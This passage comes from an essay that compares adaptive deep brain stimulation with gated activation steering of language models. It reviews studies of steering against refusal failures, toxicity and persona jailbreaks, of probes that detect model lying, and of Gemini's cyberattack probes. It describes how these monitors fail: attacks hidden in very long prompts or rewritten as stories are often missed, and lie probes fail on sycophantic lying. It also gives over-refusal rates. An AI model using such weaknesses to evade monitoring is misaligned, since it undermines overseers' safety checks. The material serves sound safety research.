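| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
| Danube 3 4B | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |
| OLMo 7B | 53.1 | 93.3 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 89.6 | 6.0 |
| Zephyr Beta 7B | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
| NeuralDaredevil 8B | 25.8 | 99.1 | 83.3 | 2.4 | 98.6 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |

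Averaged over the seven models, constant steering raised the refusal rate for harmful prompts from 44% to 93%, but it also raised the rate for harmless prompts from 2% to 85%. With gated steering, the models refused 84% of harmful prompts, nine percentage points less than with constant steering, and just under 4% of harmless ones.

This is good evidence that a gate can sort prompts, but weak evidence that gating beats constant steering at its best strength. Lee and colleagues list only one steering strength for each model, and at that strength constant steering makes most of the models useless. A lower strength might have given a better compromise. Continuous stimulation in ADAPT-PD, by contrast, had been adjusted for years.

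The harmful and harmless prompts also came from different collections, Sorry-Bench and Alpaca, so the gate may have learned partly to distinguish their styles. A second experiment reduces this concern. Lee and colleagues had a language model rewrite the same Alpaca instructions to be about sexual content, legal opinions, hate speech, crime planning or health, with similar sentence structure. Gates could still detect a single topic, and they could also combine topics. They could also work in reverse, so that a model answered questions on one topic and refused everything else. The reversed gate worked better for hate speech, which is far in meaning from the other topics, than for legal opinions.

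The scoring probably inflates all the refusal rates for harmful prompts. Lee and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if a classifier flagged it or if it contained any phrase from a list that included "harm", "violence" and "illegal". An answer that complies with a violent request may well contain one of those words and so be counted as a refusal.

### Finer gates

CAST makes one all-or-nothing decision per prompt. Dynamically scaled activation steering (DSAS), first released in December 2025, instead sets a strength for every token at every steered layer. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, train a small classifier at each layer to tell activations on toxic sentences from activations on harmless control sentences. They use its estimated probability of toxicity as the gate. For a steering vector, this gives:

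h' = h + g(h)αv, where g(h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)) and s = w · h + b

The weights w and the constant b come from training. If α = 4, a token with s = 2 has a gate value of 0.88 and gets a push of about 3.5, while a token with s = −2 has a gate value of 0.12 and gets a push of about 0.5. Every token is steered, but harmless tokens are steered very little. There is also some feedback between layers. If steering at an early layer moves an activation away from toxicity, the classifier at the next layer gives it a lower score and the push there is weaker.

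The classifiers need little data; the main experiments use 32 toxic and 32 control sentences. Each activation has thousands of entries, so a classifier trained on so few sentences could separate almost any two groups by chance. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues therefore keep only the five directions in which the activations vary most before training.

They also gave constant steering a fairer test than the one used for CAST. Raising α lowers toxicity but damages the model, so they tried many strengths for each method and reported the lowest toxicity within fixed limits on damage. They allowed perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, to rise by at most 5%, and the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, to fall by at most 3%. The test prompts came from a different dataset than the training sentences. The table shows toxicity scores in per cent.

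| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Constant steering vector | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| The same, with DSAS | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| LinEAS (learned steering), constant | 9.8 | 6.5 | 15.6 |
| The same, with DSAS | 4.0 | 2.3 | 12.8 |

DSAS lowered toxicity in every pairing. With the simple steering vector, toxicity was 23% to 37% lower than with constant steering. This improvement is far smaller than in the CAST results, as expected when constant steering is also set to its best strength. MMLU scores were almost equal by design. On the largest model, they were 74.2 without steering, 73.1 with the constant vector and 73.0 with DSAS.

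On Gemma 2, CAST left toxicity at 14.1%, three times the level under constant steering. CAST had barely changed the model's MMLU score and perplexity, so the damage budget was not the limiting factor. The gate probably stayed shut on many of the toxic prompts, where raising α has no effect. A gated method can therefore do worse than a constant one when its trigger misses too many of the prompts it should catch.

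Even when a gate opens at the right time, CAST and DSAS change every entry of the activation. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) adds two further gates that select which entries to change. In Gemma 3 4B, one of the two models tested, each activation has 2,560 entries.

The first gate is fixed in advance and keeps only the entries that carry information about the behaviour. For each entry, Fereidouni and colleagues estimate the probability that a random toxic example has a higher value than a random harmless one. A probability of 0.5 means the entry is uninformative. They keep an entry if its probability differs from 0.5 by more than seven times the standard deviation expected by chance. For toxicity, they used 5,000 examples of each kind, so they keep entries with probabilities below about 0.46 or above about 0.54.

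The second gate runs at every token. It models each entry's values as two bell curves, one for toxic text and one for harmless text, and lets steering change the entry only if its current value is more likely under the toxic curve. Suppose the toxic curve is centred on 2, the harmless one on 0, and both are equally wide. An entry with a value of 1.5 then gets steered and an entry with a value of 0.4 doesn't. The whole update, calculated entry by entry, is:

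h' = h + α · g(h) · m₁ · m₂(h) · v

Here g(h) is the gate from CAST or DSAS, and m₁ and m₂ are 1 for the entries that pass the two new gates and 0 for the others.

With a similar limit on damage, DSAS reduced the share of toxic continuations from Gemma 3 from 6.5% to 3.5% (176 of 5,000), and DSAS with GAPS reduced it to 0.48% (24 of 5,000). Most of the improvement came from the second gate, which reached 1.3% alone. The drop to 0.48% was the best result among eight combinations of model, task and gate. In the other three toxicity tests, GAPS lowered the rate from 3.6–4.1% to 2.1–2.3%. Fereidouni and colleagues also tried to remove topics such as football from a model's output. CAST and DSAS reduced mentions to about two thirds of the unsteered level, and adding GAPS reduced them to 49–61% of that level.

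They chose the cut-off of seven standard deviations on the same task and model that produced the 0.48% result. The choice matters little, since the other cut-offs they tried gave between 0.40% and 0.70%. In one topic-removal test, on Qwen 3 1.7B, they too found that CAST did worse than constant steering at high strengths, and adding GAPS did not fully fix this.

In both sets of experiments, the researchers picked the best α for each method from the same scores they reported. This makes every method look somewhat better than it would on new prompts, and it favours methods whose scores vary most between settings. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), a study of constant steering, avoids this problem by choosing the strength before the held-out tests and not revising it afterwards.

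### Floors on a projection

A different kind of gate corrects an activation only when it leaves its normal range. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) built one in *The Assistant Axis* to keep chat models in character. Developers train these models to play a helpful assistant, but a model can drift into other characters, some of them harmful, when a user demands it or a conversation becomes emotional.

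To find the direction of drift, Lu and colleagues had models play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and recorded their activations. They subtracted the average activation in full role-play from the average when the model answered as itself. The result is the Assistant Axis, written v below and scaled to length 1. They then applied "activation capping":

h' = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Despite its name, this sets a minimum projection, τ. If an activation's projection is below τ, it gets the same shortfall correction that Skifstad and colleagues use, which raises the projection to exactly τ; otherwise, the activation does not change.

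Lu and colleagues set the floor, τ, at the 25th percentile of projections over 912,000 responses, some in role and some not. That value is close to the average for the model's normal behaviour as an assistant. Projections vary from token to token, so many ordinary tokens probably fall below τ and get a small push. The method would then intervene more often than its description suggests. Capping a single layer had little useful effect. The best settings capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

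The main test used 1,100 jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, here by assigning it a harmful persona. Without steering, 65% to 89% of them worked, depending on the model. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% with no overall loss on four benchmarks, which covered following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic, the AI company where some of the researchers work, puts the reduction at roughly 50% in its summary. By either figure, at least a quarter of the jailbreaks would still succeed.

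Anthropic chose capping because constant steering towards the assistant also resists jailbreaks but risks harming the model's abilities. That is plausible, but the main benchmark results don't test it, because they compare capping with no steering. Lu and colleagues also selected the setting on the same jailbreaks and benchmarks, then checked it on a few longer conversations. In one, a simulated user became increasingly isolated, and the unsteered Qwen promised to be their companion forever. With capping, it suggested contact with other people. However, these were replays with the user's messages held fixed, so the user kept responding to things the capped model had never said.

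Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) provide the missing comparison with constant steering in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They instructed Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6-27B to be dishonest or dismissive, then tried to restore honesty and compassion through steering. They trained a classifier to find a boundary along the steering direction, and steered only the tokens on the bad side of it. They tried two rules for this. One moves the token to a fixed target well inside the good region, and the other reflects it across the boundary to the same distance on the good side.

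With the boundary at 2 and the target at 5, both rules move a token at −1 to 5. A token at 1.9, just on the wrong side of the boundary, moves to 5 under the target rule but only to 2.1 under the mirror rule.

For constant steering and each of the two gated methods, Herbster and colleagues chose the layer and strength with the best honesty or compassion score, provided that the text stayed at least 90% as coherent as normal. In Llama, all three methods then scored about 62 to 77 out of 100 for honesty and 71 to 78 for compassion. Gating did not clearly improve the behaviour itself.

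The side effects did differ. Constant steering lowered Llama's scores on all three ability benchmarks, while the mirror rule preserved them best. In conversations of five and ten turns, constant steering made the model repeat itself the most. In the ten-turn conversations, it also made the text steadily less coherent, while the text stayed coherent under both gated rules. Constant steering was also more fragile, since a small change in layer or strength could spoil its results.

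The target rule clearly failed in one case, when Herbster and colleagues steered Llama towards honesty. Ordinary text with nothing dishonest in it lay near or below the boundary, so the gate opened and the rule moved this text all the way to the target, which harmed the model's abilities. The mirror rule used the same boundary but did much less harm, probably because it barely moves tokens close to the boundary. When false triggers are likely, it seems safer to make the correction grow with distance from the boundary.

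Capping has a similar problem outside English. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) measured where Qwen 3 32B normally sits along the Assistant Axis in 31 languages. English was the only language in which its average position was above the floor that Lu and colleagues had calibrated in English. In the other 30 languages, capping would push the model even when it was behaving normally, and would push hardest in the languages with the least text on the web. The gate would therefore act almost like constant steering in those languages. Yoo and colleagues measured only the positions, so we don't know how much the extra steering would harm the answers.

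### From benchmarks to real use

These experiments are fairly strong evidence that gating reduces the side effects of steering, and that this leaves room for a stronger α. They are weaker evidence of how much gating would help in practice, partly because nearly half the prompts in Lee and colleagues' test were harmful, a far higher share than most chatbots receive. Suppose that only 1 prompt in 100 is harmful and that the average rates in their table still apply. Out of 10,000 prompts, the gated model would refuse about 40 more harmful ones than the unsteered model, but also about 180 more harmless ones. That is between four and five additional wrong refusals for each additional harmful prompt refused. The gate is still far better than constant steering, which would wrongly refuse more than 8,000 prompts, but leaving the model unsteered might be better than either.

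The narrow range of models tested is another limitation. Most of the toxicity results come from models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights. The largest model in these comparisons has 70 billion, and all are open models, because steering needs access to the activations. Some also had unusually weak defences. The developers of NeuralDaredevil, for example, had deliberately removed its tendency to refuse. By contrast, Qwen 1.5 32B already refused 81% of harmful prompts without steering, and the gate added only six percentage points. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no frontier models or models trained to reason at length before answering.

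Most of the tests also stop after one answer, although steering can fail gradually. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tested constant steering of Qwen3-8B in 20-turn conversations. With a standard steering vector, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the intended topic fell from 36% to 10%, because the model got stuck repeating itself. Herbster and colleagues' results suggest a gate would help, but their longest conversations had ten turns, and another copy of the model played the user.

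Gates trained on 50 scenarios can also work in settings quite different from the original test prompts. On MASK, a separate benchmark of honesty under pressure, Llama's score rose from 54% to 81% with the target rule and 76% with the mirror rule. In Among Us, a game in which hidden impostors lie to the other players, steering only the impostors towards honesty raised the other players' share of wins from 49% to 95% with the target rule and 80% with the mirror rule. Both tests compared gated steering with no steering, so they don't show that the gate was needed.

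Adaptive DBS looked much less promising once trials moved from the hospital to patients' homes, and gated steering has not yet had a comparable test. No company appears to have published results from a product that uses it. The closest example is a public demonstration that Anthropic set up with Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of models. The demonstration lets visitors chat with a capped model and an ordinary one. Lu and colleagues list the use of capping in production among the unsolved problems.

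## How reliable the trigger signal is in brains and in models

A misleading signal makes adaptive DBS or gated steering act at the wrong time. In *A systematic review of local field potential physiomarkers in Parkinson's disease* (2022), van Wijk, de Bie and Beudel say an ideal signal for adaptive DBS would indicate symptom severity, appear in every patient, and suit implant technology. Beta power, the signal neurologists know best in Parkinson's disease, does not fully meet any of these criteria.

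### How many patients have a usable signal

In ADAPT-PD, clinicians looked for a peak of at least 1.2 microvolts between 8 and 30 cycles per second. According to *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy*, they found one on both sides of the brain in 65% of patients on medication and 78% off it, and on at least one side in 85% and 92% respectively. Levodopa suppresses beta activity, which probably explains part of the difference, but nine patients had also left the trial before the off-medication test, some perhaps because they lacked a signal.

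These rates are probably too high. The frequency range included alpha oscillations, which are slower than beta and made up about a fifth of the peaks on medication. Some doctors had also checked for a peak before enrolling a patient. An algorithm that searched the on-medication recordings found a peak in only 71% of patients. Koeglsperger and colleagues report that in another group of 91 patients, recordings during surgery showed beta on both sides of the brain in just 47%. They suspect that much of the gap comes from differences in how the band was defined and when the recordings were made.

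Eleven people in ADAPT-PD had no usable peak. Interference spoiled the signal in six of them, the peak was too weak or outside the range in four, and one left before anyone recorded a signal. A better sensor might have found a peak in those six with interference.

### How closely beta follows symptoms

Differences in beta power explain about 17% to 20% of the variation in motor symptoms between patients, according to Koeglsperger and colleagues, which is a correlation of little more than 0.4. Results vary widely between studies. In about 20 patients off medication, *The Parkinsonian Subthalamic Network* found that the slower part of the beta band explained a third of the variation. *Subthalamic nucleus phase–amplitude coupling correlates with motor impairment in Parkinson's disease* found no correlation above 0.33, or 11% of the variation, although its symptom scores dated from months before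 surgery. According to *Beyond beta rhythms*, a study across several hospitals, it is uncertain whether beta is the most reliable sign of motor impairment.

But these figures compare patients with one another, whereas an adaptive stimulator responds to changes within one patient. Suppose one patient's beta varies between 1 and 2 microvolts and another's between 4 and 5, while both go from mild to severe symptoms. Beta would be a poor guide to which patient is worse off, but it could still track each patient's own symptoms perfectly, in which case a stimulator with a separate threshold for each patient would work well. Koeglsperger and colleagues defend beta with this argument, and the logic is sound.

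The evidence from individual patients is encouraging, but there is less of it. *Subthalamic beta dynamics mirror parkinsonian bradykinesia* recorded people as they repeated a wrist movement. Beta dropped at first, as it normally does during movement, then gradually rose again as the movements became smaller and less frequent. *The Parkinsonian Subthalamic Network* compared the same patients before and after levodopa. The change in beta explained only 39% of the change in symptoms, though this was twice the usual figure for differences between patients.

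Comparing patients with themselves doesn't help with symptoms that beta doesn't track, mainly tremor. Beta also changes for reasons other than Parkinson's symptoms. It falls during sleep, and a study reviewed in *Local Field Potential Biomarkers of Non‐Motor Symptoms in Parkinson's Disease* found that painful pressure raises it. *Coupling between beta band and high frequency oscillations* notes that beta does not fall under stimulation in some patients. In those patients, a beta-triggered device loses its feedback.

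Oddly, patients with tremor did no worse than others in recent trials of adaptive DBS. One explanation that Koeglsperger and colleagues consider is that success depends less on the control algorithm than on something all the treatments share. If so, using a valid trigger rather than an invalid one would improve outcomes less than one would expect.

### Interference and drift

The average peak in ADAPT-PD was about 2 microvolts when patients were off medication, weak enough for heartbeats and body movements to trigger or suppress stimulation by mistake. Current implants use amplitude limits, smoothing, and a waiting period after each change to try to prevent these errors, but Koeglsperger and colleagues consider these measures inadequate against movement. If dyskinesia adds power in the beta band, the device may respond with more stimulation and make the dyskinesia worse. The eight-patient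 study *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* lists wrong adjustments caused by artefacts among its main programming problems.

Surgery also temporarily weakens beta and relieves symptoms, because inserting an electrode disturbs the surrounding tissue. Doctors call this the stun effect. In *Electrophysiological changes in the acute phase after deep brain stimulation surgery*, Feldmann, Soriano and colleagues followed 12 patients and found that beta rose for about three to four weeks before levelling off. *Temporal dynamics of beta power related to the stun effect* (2025) followed 32 patients at home and put the turning point at 24 to 40 days. Beta kept rising even after doctors switched on the stimulation, which normally lowers it.

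The weak signal in those weeks partly reflects real improvement in the patients. In one group of 74, motor scores fell by 18% on average within two days of surgery. But if a doctor sets the threshold in the first week, beta may exceed it most of the time by the sixth, and the stimulator will rarely turn down. Koeglsperger and colleagues therefore advise waiting at least a month before starting adaptive DBS. The hospital trials by Little and colleagues and by Bocci and colleagues took place within days of surgery, so both teams calibrated their devices before the signal had recovered.

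After that, beta is fairly steady. Neumann, Staub and colleagues (2016), in *Long term recordings of subthalamic ocillatory activity in patients with Parkinson's disease*, found that it was stable over eight months and correlated with symptoms at 0.47 across all visits. Koeglsperger and colleagues report stability over years, citing studies such as *Long‐Term Stability of Spatial Distribution and Peak Dynamics of Subthalamic Beta Power*. But beta varies within and between days and shifts with medication, so doctors need to review the thresholds from time to time.

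### Depression, which has no agreed signal

Doctors treating Parkinson's disease can start with beta activity, but beta has only weak and inconsistent links with mood, and psychiatry has no agreed substitute. Scangos and colleagues (2021), in *Closed-loop neuromodulation in an individual with treatment-resistant depression*, therefore searched for a signal in the patient they were treating. They placed temporary electrodes at several sites in her brain and recorded for days while tracking her symptoms. Gamma activity in her amygdala, a region involved in emotion, was higher when her symptoms were worse. They then implanted a device that detected this activity and stimulated a different region, near the ventral striatum, where test stimulation had improved her mood. Her depression lifted quickly, and the improvement lasted.

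Searching for a trigger signal in each patient avoids the problem of differences between patients, but it requires additional surgery. It also involves comparing many candidate signals over a few days, and some of them will match the symptoms by chance. One success can't show how often the search would work in other people.

A probe is similarly specific to one model, since researchers train it on the model they will use it in. They can also collect thousands of labelled examples, whereas Scangos and colleagues had days of recordings from one woman. The extra data makes the probe less likely to rely on a chance correlation, but doesn't remove the risk of a systematic one.

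### What a probe detects

Interference from heartbeats and weak beta peaks make brain signals hard to measure, but such problems rarely arise in a language model. Even a perfect recording of beta would be a poor guide to tremor, because it is unclear what beta indicates about tremor. Probes have the same weakness, since it can be unclear what a probe's output indicates about the model even when the activations are measured accurately.

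*Rift* (2026) trained a probe on a small Qwen model to distinguish lies about geography from honest answers. The probe then separated lies from honest answers about science and history perfectly, but it may not be a general lie detector. The same prompt template produced the lies in every subject, and the paper concedes that the probe may have learned the template. A template can mislead a probe much as a heartbeat misleads a stimulator, even though the software reads the model's activations without error. A stricter test would train the probe on lies produced one way and test it on lies produced another way.

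Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) ran a test of that sort on Llama 3.3 70B in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained probes on true and false statements of five types: definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They scored each probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own type, and the probes transferred well between types.

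They then tried two unusual forms of lying. In one, the model answered a science question, then switched to a different answer after a user who claimed expertise preferred it. In the other, the prompt told the model to play a dishonest person, so a true statement broke the user's expectation and counted as the lie. The probes scored about 0.55 on both, barely better than chance. A probe trained on the dishonest-person examples scored 0.28 on ordinary statements, which means it usually ranked honest statements as more deceptive than lies. A gate built on it would tend to open for honest answers rather than lies.

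Training on all the types together restored high scores on all of them. This helps with every kind of lie that a developer has thought to collect, but Ying and colleagues warn that new kinds may still go undetected. Specialised probes don't easily solve this problem either. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained a probe for each of 16 types of deception, and the matching probe was among the three best detectors for only eight of those types.

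#### Why transfer fails

Ying and colleagues can predict most of these failures from the geometry of the probes. Each probe has a list of weights, w, and two probes that weight the activation similarly ought to transfer to each other. The usual measure of similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treats all entries of the activation alike. But activations vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others, and a difference between two probes doesn't matter where the activations barely vary. The corrected measure is:

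similarity = (w_A · Σw_B) / √((w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much each entry varies and how much the entries vary together. Suppose activations have two uncorrelated entries with variances of 100 and 1, and the two probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). The ordinary cosine is −0.8, as if the probes were nearly opposite. The corrected similarity is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83, because the first entry accounts for most of the variance in both probes' scores.

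Across pairs of datasets, the corrected measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. However, it requires a probe trained on the new type of text, so developers can't use it to predict poor transfer to a type that nobody has collected.

### Long prompts, languages and retraining

The most practical evidence comes from Google DeepMind, which used its findings to deploy probes in Gemini. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes only monitor prompts, but a steering gate would face the same difficulties.

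Long prompts caused the worst failure. They contained whole code repositories and averaged more than 900,000 tokens in the harmless set. The attack was a short request somewhere in the code. The table shows error rates for five probes.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
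| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention, trained on short prompts | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention within 10-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Averaging scores over the whole prompt explains the first row. Suppose each token of an attack scores 5, each harmless token scores −1, and the probe raises an alarm when the average is above 0. An attack of 100 tokens averages 2 in a prompt of 200 tokens, but almost exactly −1 in a prompt of 900,000, so the probe misses it. Using the highest moving average avoids this dilution, but it lets a few harmless tokens that look suspicious set off the alarm. The probe that uses the highest moving average also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

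An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily, but it also missed the attack in long prompts unless it had trained on such prompts, which cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Kramár and colleagues chose a probe that calculates the weighted average within short windows and uses the highest average. It worked on long prompts after training only on short ones.

The chosen probe did worse on disguised attacks, missing 42% of those that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier on the same prompts, missed 21%, but the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

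Language is a less explored risk. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* tested only English and leaves other languages as an open question. Yoo and colleagues found that a floor set in English on the Assistant Axis was too high for normal behaviour in 30 other languages. The direction may still mean the same thing in those languages, but the threshold would need resetting, as it does after brain surgery.

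Further training can also change the signal. Ying and colleagues compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with the chat models built from them. They trained fresh probes on each version, using every type of statement except the ethical ones, and tested them on lies told to please a user. In the 70-billion-weight Llama, the AUROC was 0.74 for the base model and 0.62 for the chat model. Training had apparently made the model represent this kind of lying less like other falsehoods. Developers therefore need to retest a probe after each update.

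Some probes are more reliable when conditions change. *Legible Failures* (2026) studied cases in which a model mixes up which details in a prompt belong together. A probe detected these errors better than the model's own confidence did. This held in all six models when the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the amount of interfering material changed, and in five when two of these changed at once. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026), some probes were trained only on a few activation directions that separate harmful from harmless characters. They transferred better between datasets than probes trained on full activations, perhaps because they had fewer irrelevant details to learn from.

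### Why a readable state can be hard to change

Once a probe detects a state reliably, the obvious way to change it is to steer along the direction the probe reads. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) tried this with a model of 2.6 billion weights that runs its layers four times for each token. A probe read the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning on logic puzzles, before the model gave any answer, and predicted whether the answer would be right. Its AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in its tokens.

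The probe succeeded partly by detecting which questions were hard. But when the model had answered the same question once correctly and once incorrectly, the probe ranked the correct attempt higher 74% of the time, so it was also detecting something about the reasoning.

Kirin then tried seven ways of choosing a direction to add to the model's activations to make it succeed more often. They included using the probe's weights, using the difference between the average activations of successful and unsuccessful answers, and training small networks to produce a helpful direction. None gave a consistent gain on new questions. One of the trained networks raised its reward during training but did no better than a random direction on 12 new tasks. The steering changed the model's answers without making them correct more often. These tests were small, so they don't rule out a modest benefit.

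A toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose activations have two entries, and later layers use only the first. The average activation is (1, 4) when the state is present and (−1, −4) when it is absent. The difference is (2, 8), or about (0.24, 0.97) after rescaling to length 1. This is an excellent direction for a probe because the second entry changes so much. But steering along it with α = 2 moves the probe's score by 2 and the first entry by only 0.49. Most of the push goes into the second entry, which is a by-product of the state and has no effect on later layers.

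Ying and colleagues found signs of this in a smaller Llama model. They steered it along the direction that best detected truth across all their types, and along others that worked for only one type, then measured how strongly it favoured correct answers over wrong ones on factual questions. Most of the specialised directions strengthened this preference, while the general one weakened it. The effects were all small and changed the model's confidence more than its answers. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a blend of specialised ones, and that the model uses only some of these for any given task.

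Kirin tested another explanation, that the interventions could not reach the directions that matter for success, and found no support for it. The remaining explanations are that the layers distort the intervention, that safe doses are too weak, and that nothing in training had linked these directions to good outcomes. A simpler reason may be that a right answer depends on many steps of reasoning, and no single intervention can correct a step the model got wrong.

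*Legible Failures* had more success with a task that differs in just this respect. The probe identifies which of six possible answers the activations support. If the model's output differs, the software steers towards the probe's answer; otherwise it does nothing. Accuracy rose in all eight models tested. In these cases the model had already computed the right answer but failed to output it, so the steering only had to change the output.

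Neurologists similarly ask whether beta causes slow movement or is a by-product of it. *Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation in the Beta Frequency Range* tested this by stimulating at beta frequencies. Beta power in the cortex rose and movement slowed, which suggests that beta does some harm itself, although the pulses may also have slowed movement in other ways. Treatment does not depend on the answer, because an adaptive stimulator uses beta only as a trigger for electrical pulses, which doctors knew relieved symptoms long before they used beta this way. Scangos and colleagues even recorded from one region and stimulated another.

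Steering can also use separate directions for detection and intervention, as CAST does with its condition and behaviour vectors. A gate that scores activations by their projection onto its own steering vector assumes that one direction serves both purposes. Developers can test the vector without a gate by applying it to examples already known to be in the target state. If it fails on those examples, a better trigger won't fix it. The probe may still be useful for something other than steering. When Kirin let the model answer only the 70% of questions on which a probe was most confident, 92.6% of its answers were right, compared with 88.4% when Kirin selected questions using simpler features such as length.

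### When the state is rare

Even a valid probe will raise mostly false alarms if the state it detects is rare. Take 100,000 prompts, of which 1 in 1,000 puts the model in a state that calls for steering. A probe with 95% sensitivity detects 95 of those 100 cases. If it also has a false-alarm rate of 1%, it fires on 999 of the other 99,900 prompts. Only 95 of its 1,094 triggers are correct, or about 9%. In general:

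share of triggers that are correct = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Here p is how common the state is, s is the sensitivity and f is the false-alarm rate. For a rare state, f matters far more than s. In this example, halving the false alarms would raise the share from 8.7% to 16%, while perfect sensitivity would raise it only to 9.1%.

A beta-triggered stimulator has an easier task because the state it detects is common. If a patient needs stimulation for 40% of the day, a detector with the same error rates is correct in 98% of its triggers. A gate detects a rare state, which makes gating worthwhile but also means that most of its triggers are false. In the example, the gate steers only about 1% of prompts, but its side effects fall mainly on prompts that didn't need steering.

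On a test set in which half the prompts are positive, 99% of the same probe's triggers would be correct. Kramár and colleagues published error rates that allow a more realistic estimate. Their chosen probe missed 8.6% of short attacks and flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. If 1 prompt in 1,000 were an attack, about 12% of its alarms would be correct. Another of their probes, designed by an automated search, flagged only 0.1% of ordinary prompts, and just under half of its alarms would be correct at that attack rate. When they set thresholds, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack.

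A second check can also help. Kramár and colleagues used the probe's result when its score was very high or very low and sent the uncertain 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than the probe or Gemini alone, though the error estimates had wide margins of uncertainty. In the worked example, requiring two independent probes to agree would make 90% of triggers correct and miss about 10% of cases. In practice, probes trained on the same examples tend to make the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

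A rare state also leaves researchers with few training examples. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) found that a few positive examples can be enough if there are many negative ones, which ordinary traffic supplies. But its test included spam, an easy concept for language models. When a model wrote extra spam messages to enlarge the training set, some were very similar to one another. According to the paper, generated examples would probably be worse for a behaviour that the model barely understands.

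## Setting the threshold and the moment of intervention

Even with a reliable signal, someone has to decide how high it must rise before the dose changes and how quickly the dose should then change. ADAPT-PD tested two controllers that differ greatly on both points.

### A fast controller and a slow one

The single-threshold mode targets bursts of beta activity longer than about half a second, which are common when medication has worn off. According to *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy*, the stimulator calculates beta power every 100 milliseconds. If power stays above the threshold for a period the clinician sets, between 200 and 500 milliseconds, the current rises to its upper limit within another 250 milliseconds. The current falls just as fast after power has stayed below the threshold. Full current therefore arrives at least 450 milliseconds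 after a burst begins, so this mode can shorten long bursts but misses brief ones.

The dual-threshold mode follows slower changes, such as the rise and fall of levodopa over several hours. When beta power stays above the upper threshold for one or two seconds, the current starts to rise at a default rate that covers the whole range in 2.5 minutes. When power falls below the lower threshold, the current declines over 5 minutes. While power is between the thresholds, the current stays constant.

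Bronte-Stewart, Petrucci and colleagues (2020) explain the reasoning behind this design in *Evolution of Control Variables and Policies for Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation*. Beta power falls steadily as stimulation gets stronger, so each level of stimulation has a matching level of beta. They found the weakest stimulation that relieved a patient's slowness acceptably and set the upper threshold at the beta power measured there. Beta above this threshold suggests that the patient needs more than the minimum stimulation. They set the lower threshold halfway between the upper threshold and the beta power at the strongest stimulation without side effects.

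### Where to put the thresholds

Koeglsperger and colleagues give a simpler rule based on the range of the signal. Suppose beta power has a baseline of 1.0 and a peak of 3.0, which makes the range 2.0. The single threshold goes at the baseline plus half the range, and the dual thresholds go a fifth of the range in from each end:

single threshold = 1.0 + 0.5 × 2.0 = 2.0

lower threshold = 1.0 + 0.2 × 2.0 = 1.4

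upper threshold = 3.0 − 0.2 × 2.0 = 2.6

A steady reading of 2.3 then produces full current in the single mode and no change in the dual mode.

Other rules give different thresholds. *Unraveling the complexities of programming neural adaptive deep brain stimulation* describes a traditional single threshold at 75% of the beta power without stimulation, so a power of 3.0 gives a threshold of 2.25. In the eight-patient study *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, doctors followed the manufacturer's guidance and started with the 25th and 75th percentiles of daytime beta as the lower and upper thresholds. Under this rule, a quarter of the calibration readings always lie above the upper threshold, however much of that time the patient was unwell. If beta stays near 1.0 for most of the day and peaks only briefly, the 75th percentile might be 1.2, far below the 2.6 in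 the example.

The rules differ partly because nobody knows the best target range for beta. Doctors therefore start with a guess at the threshold and correct it when they see how the patient responds.

### Rapid switching

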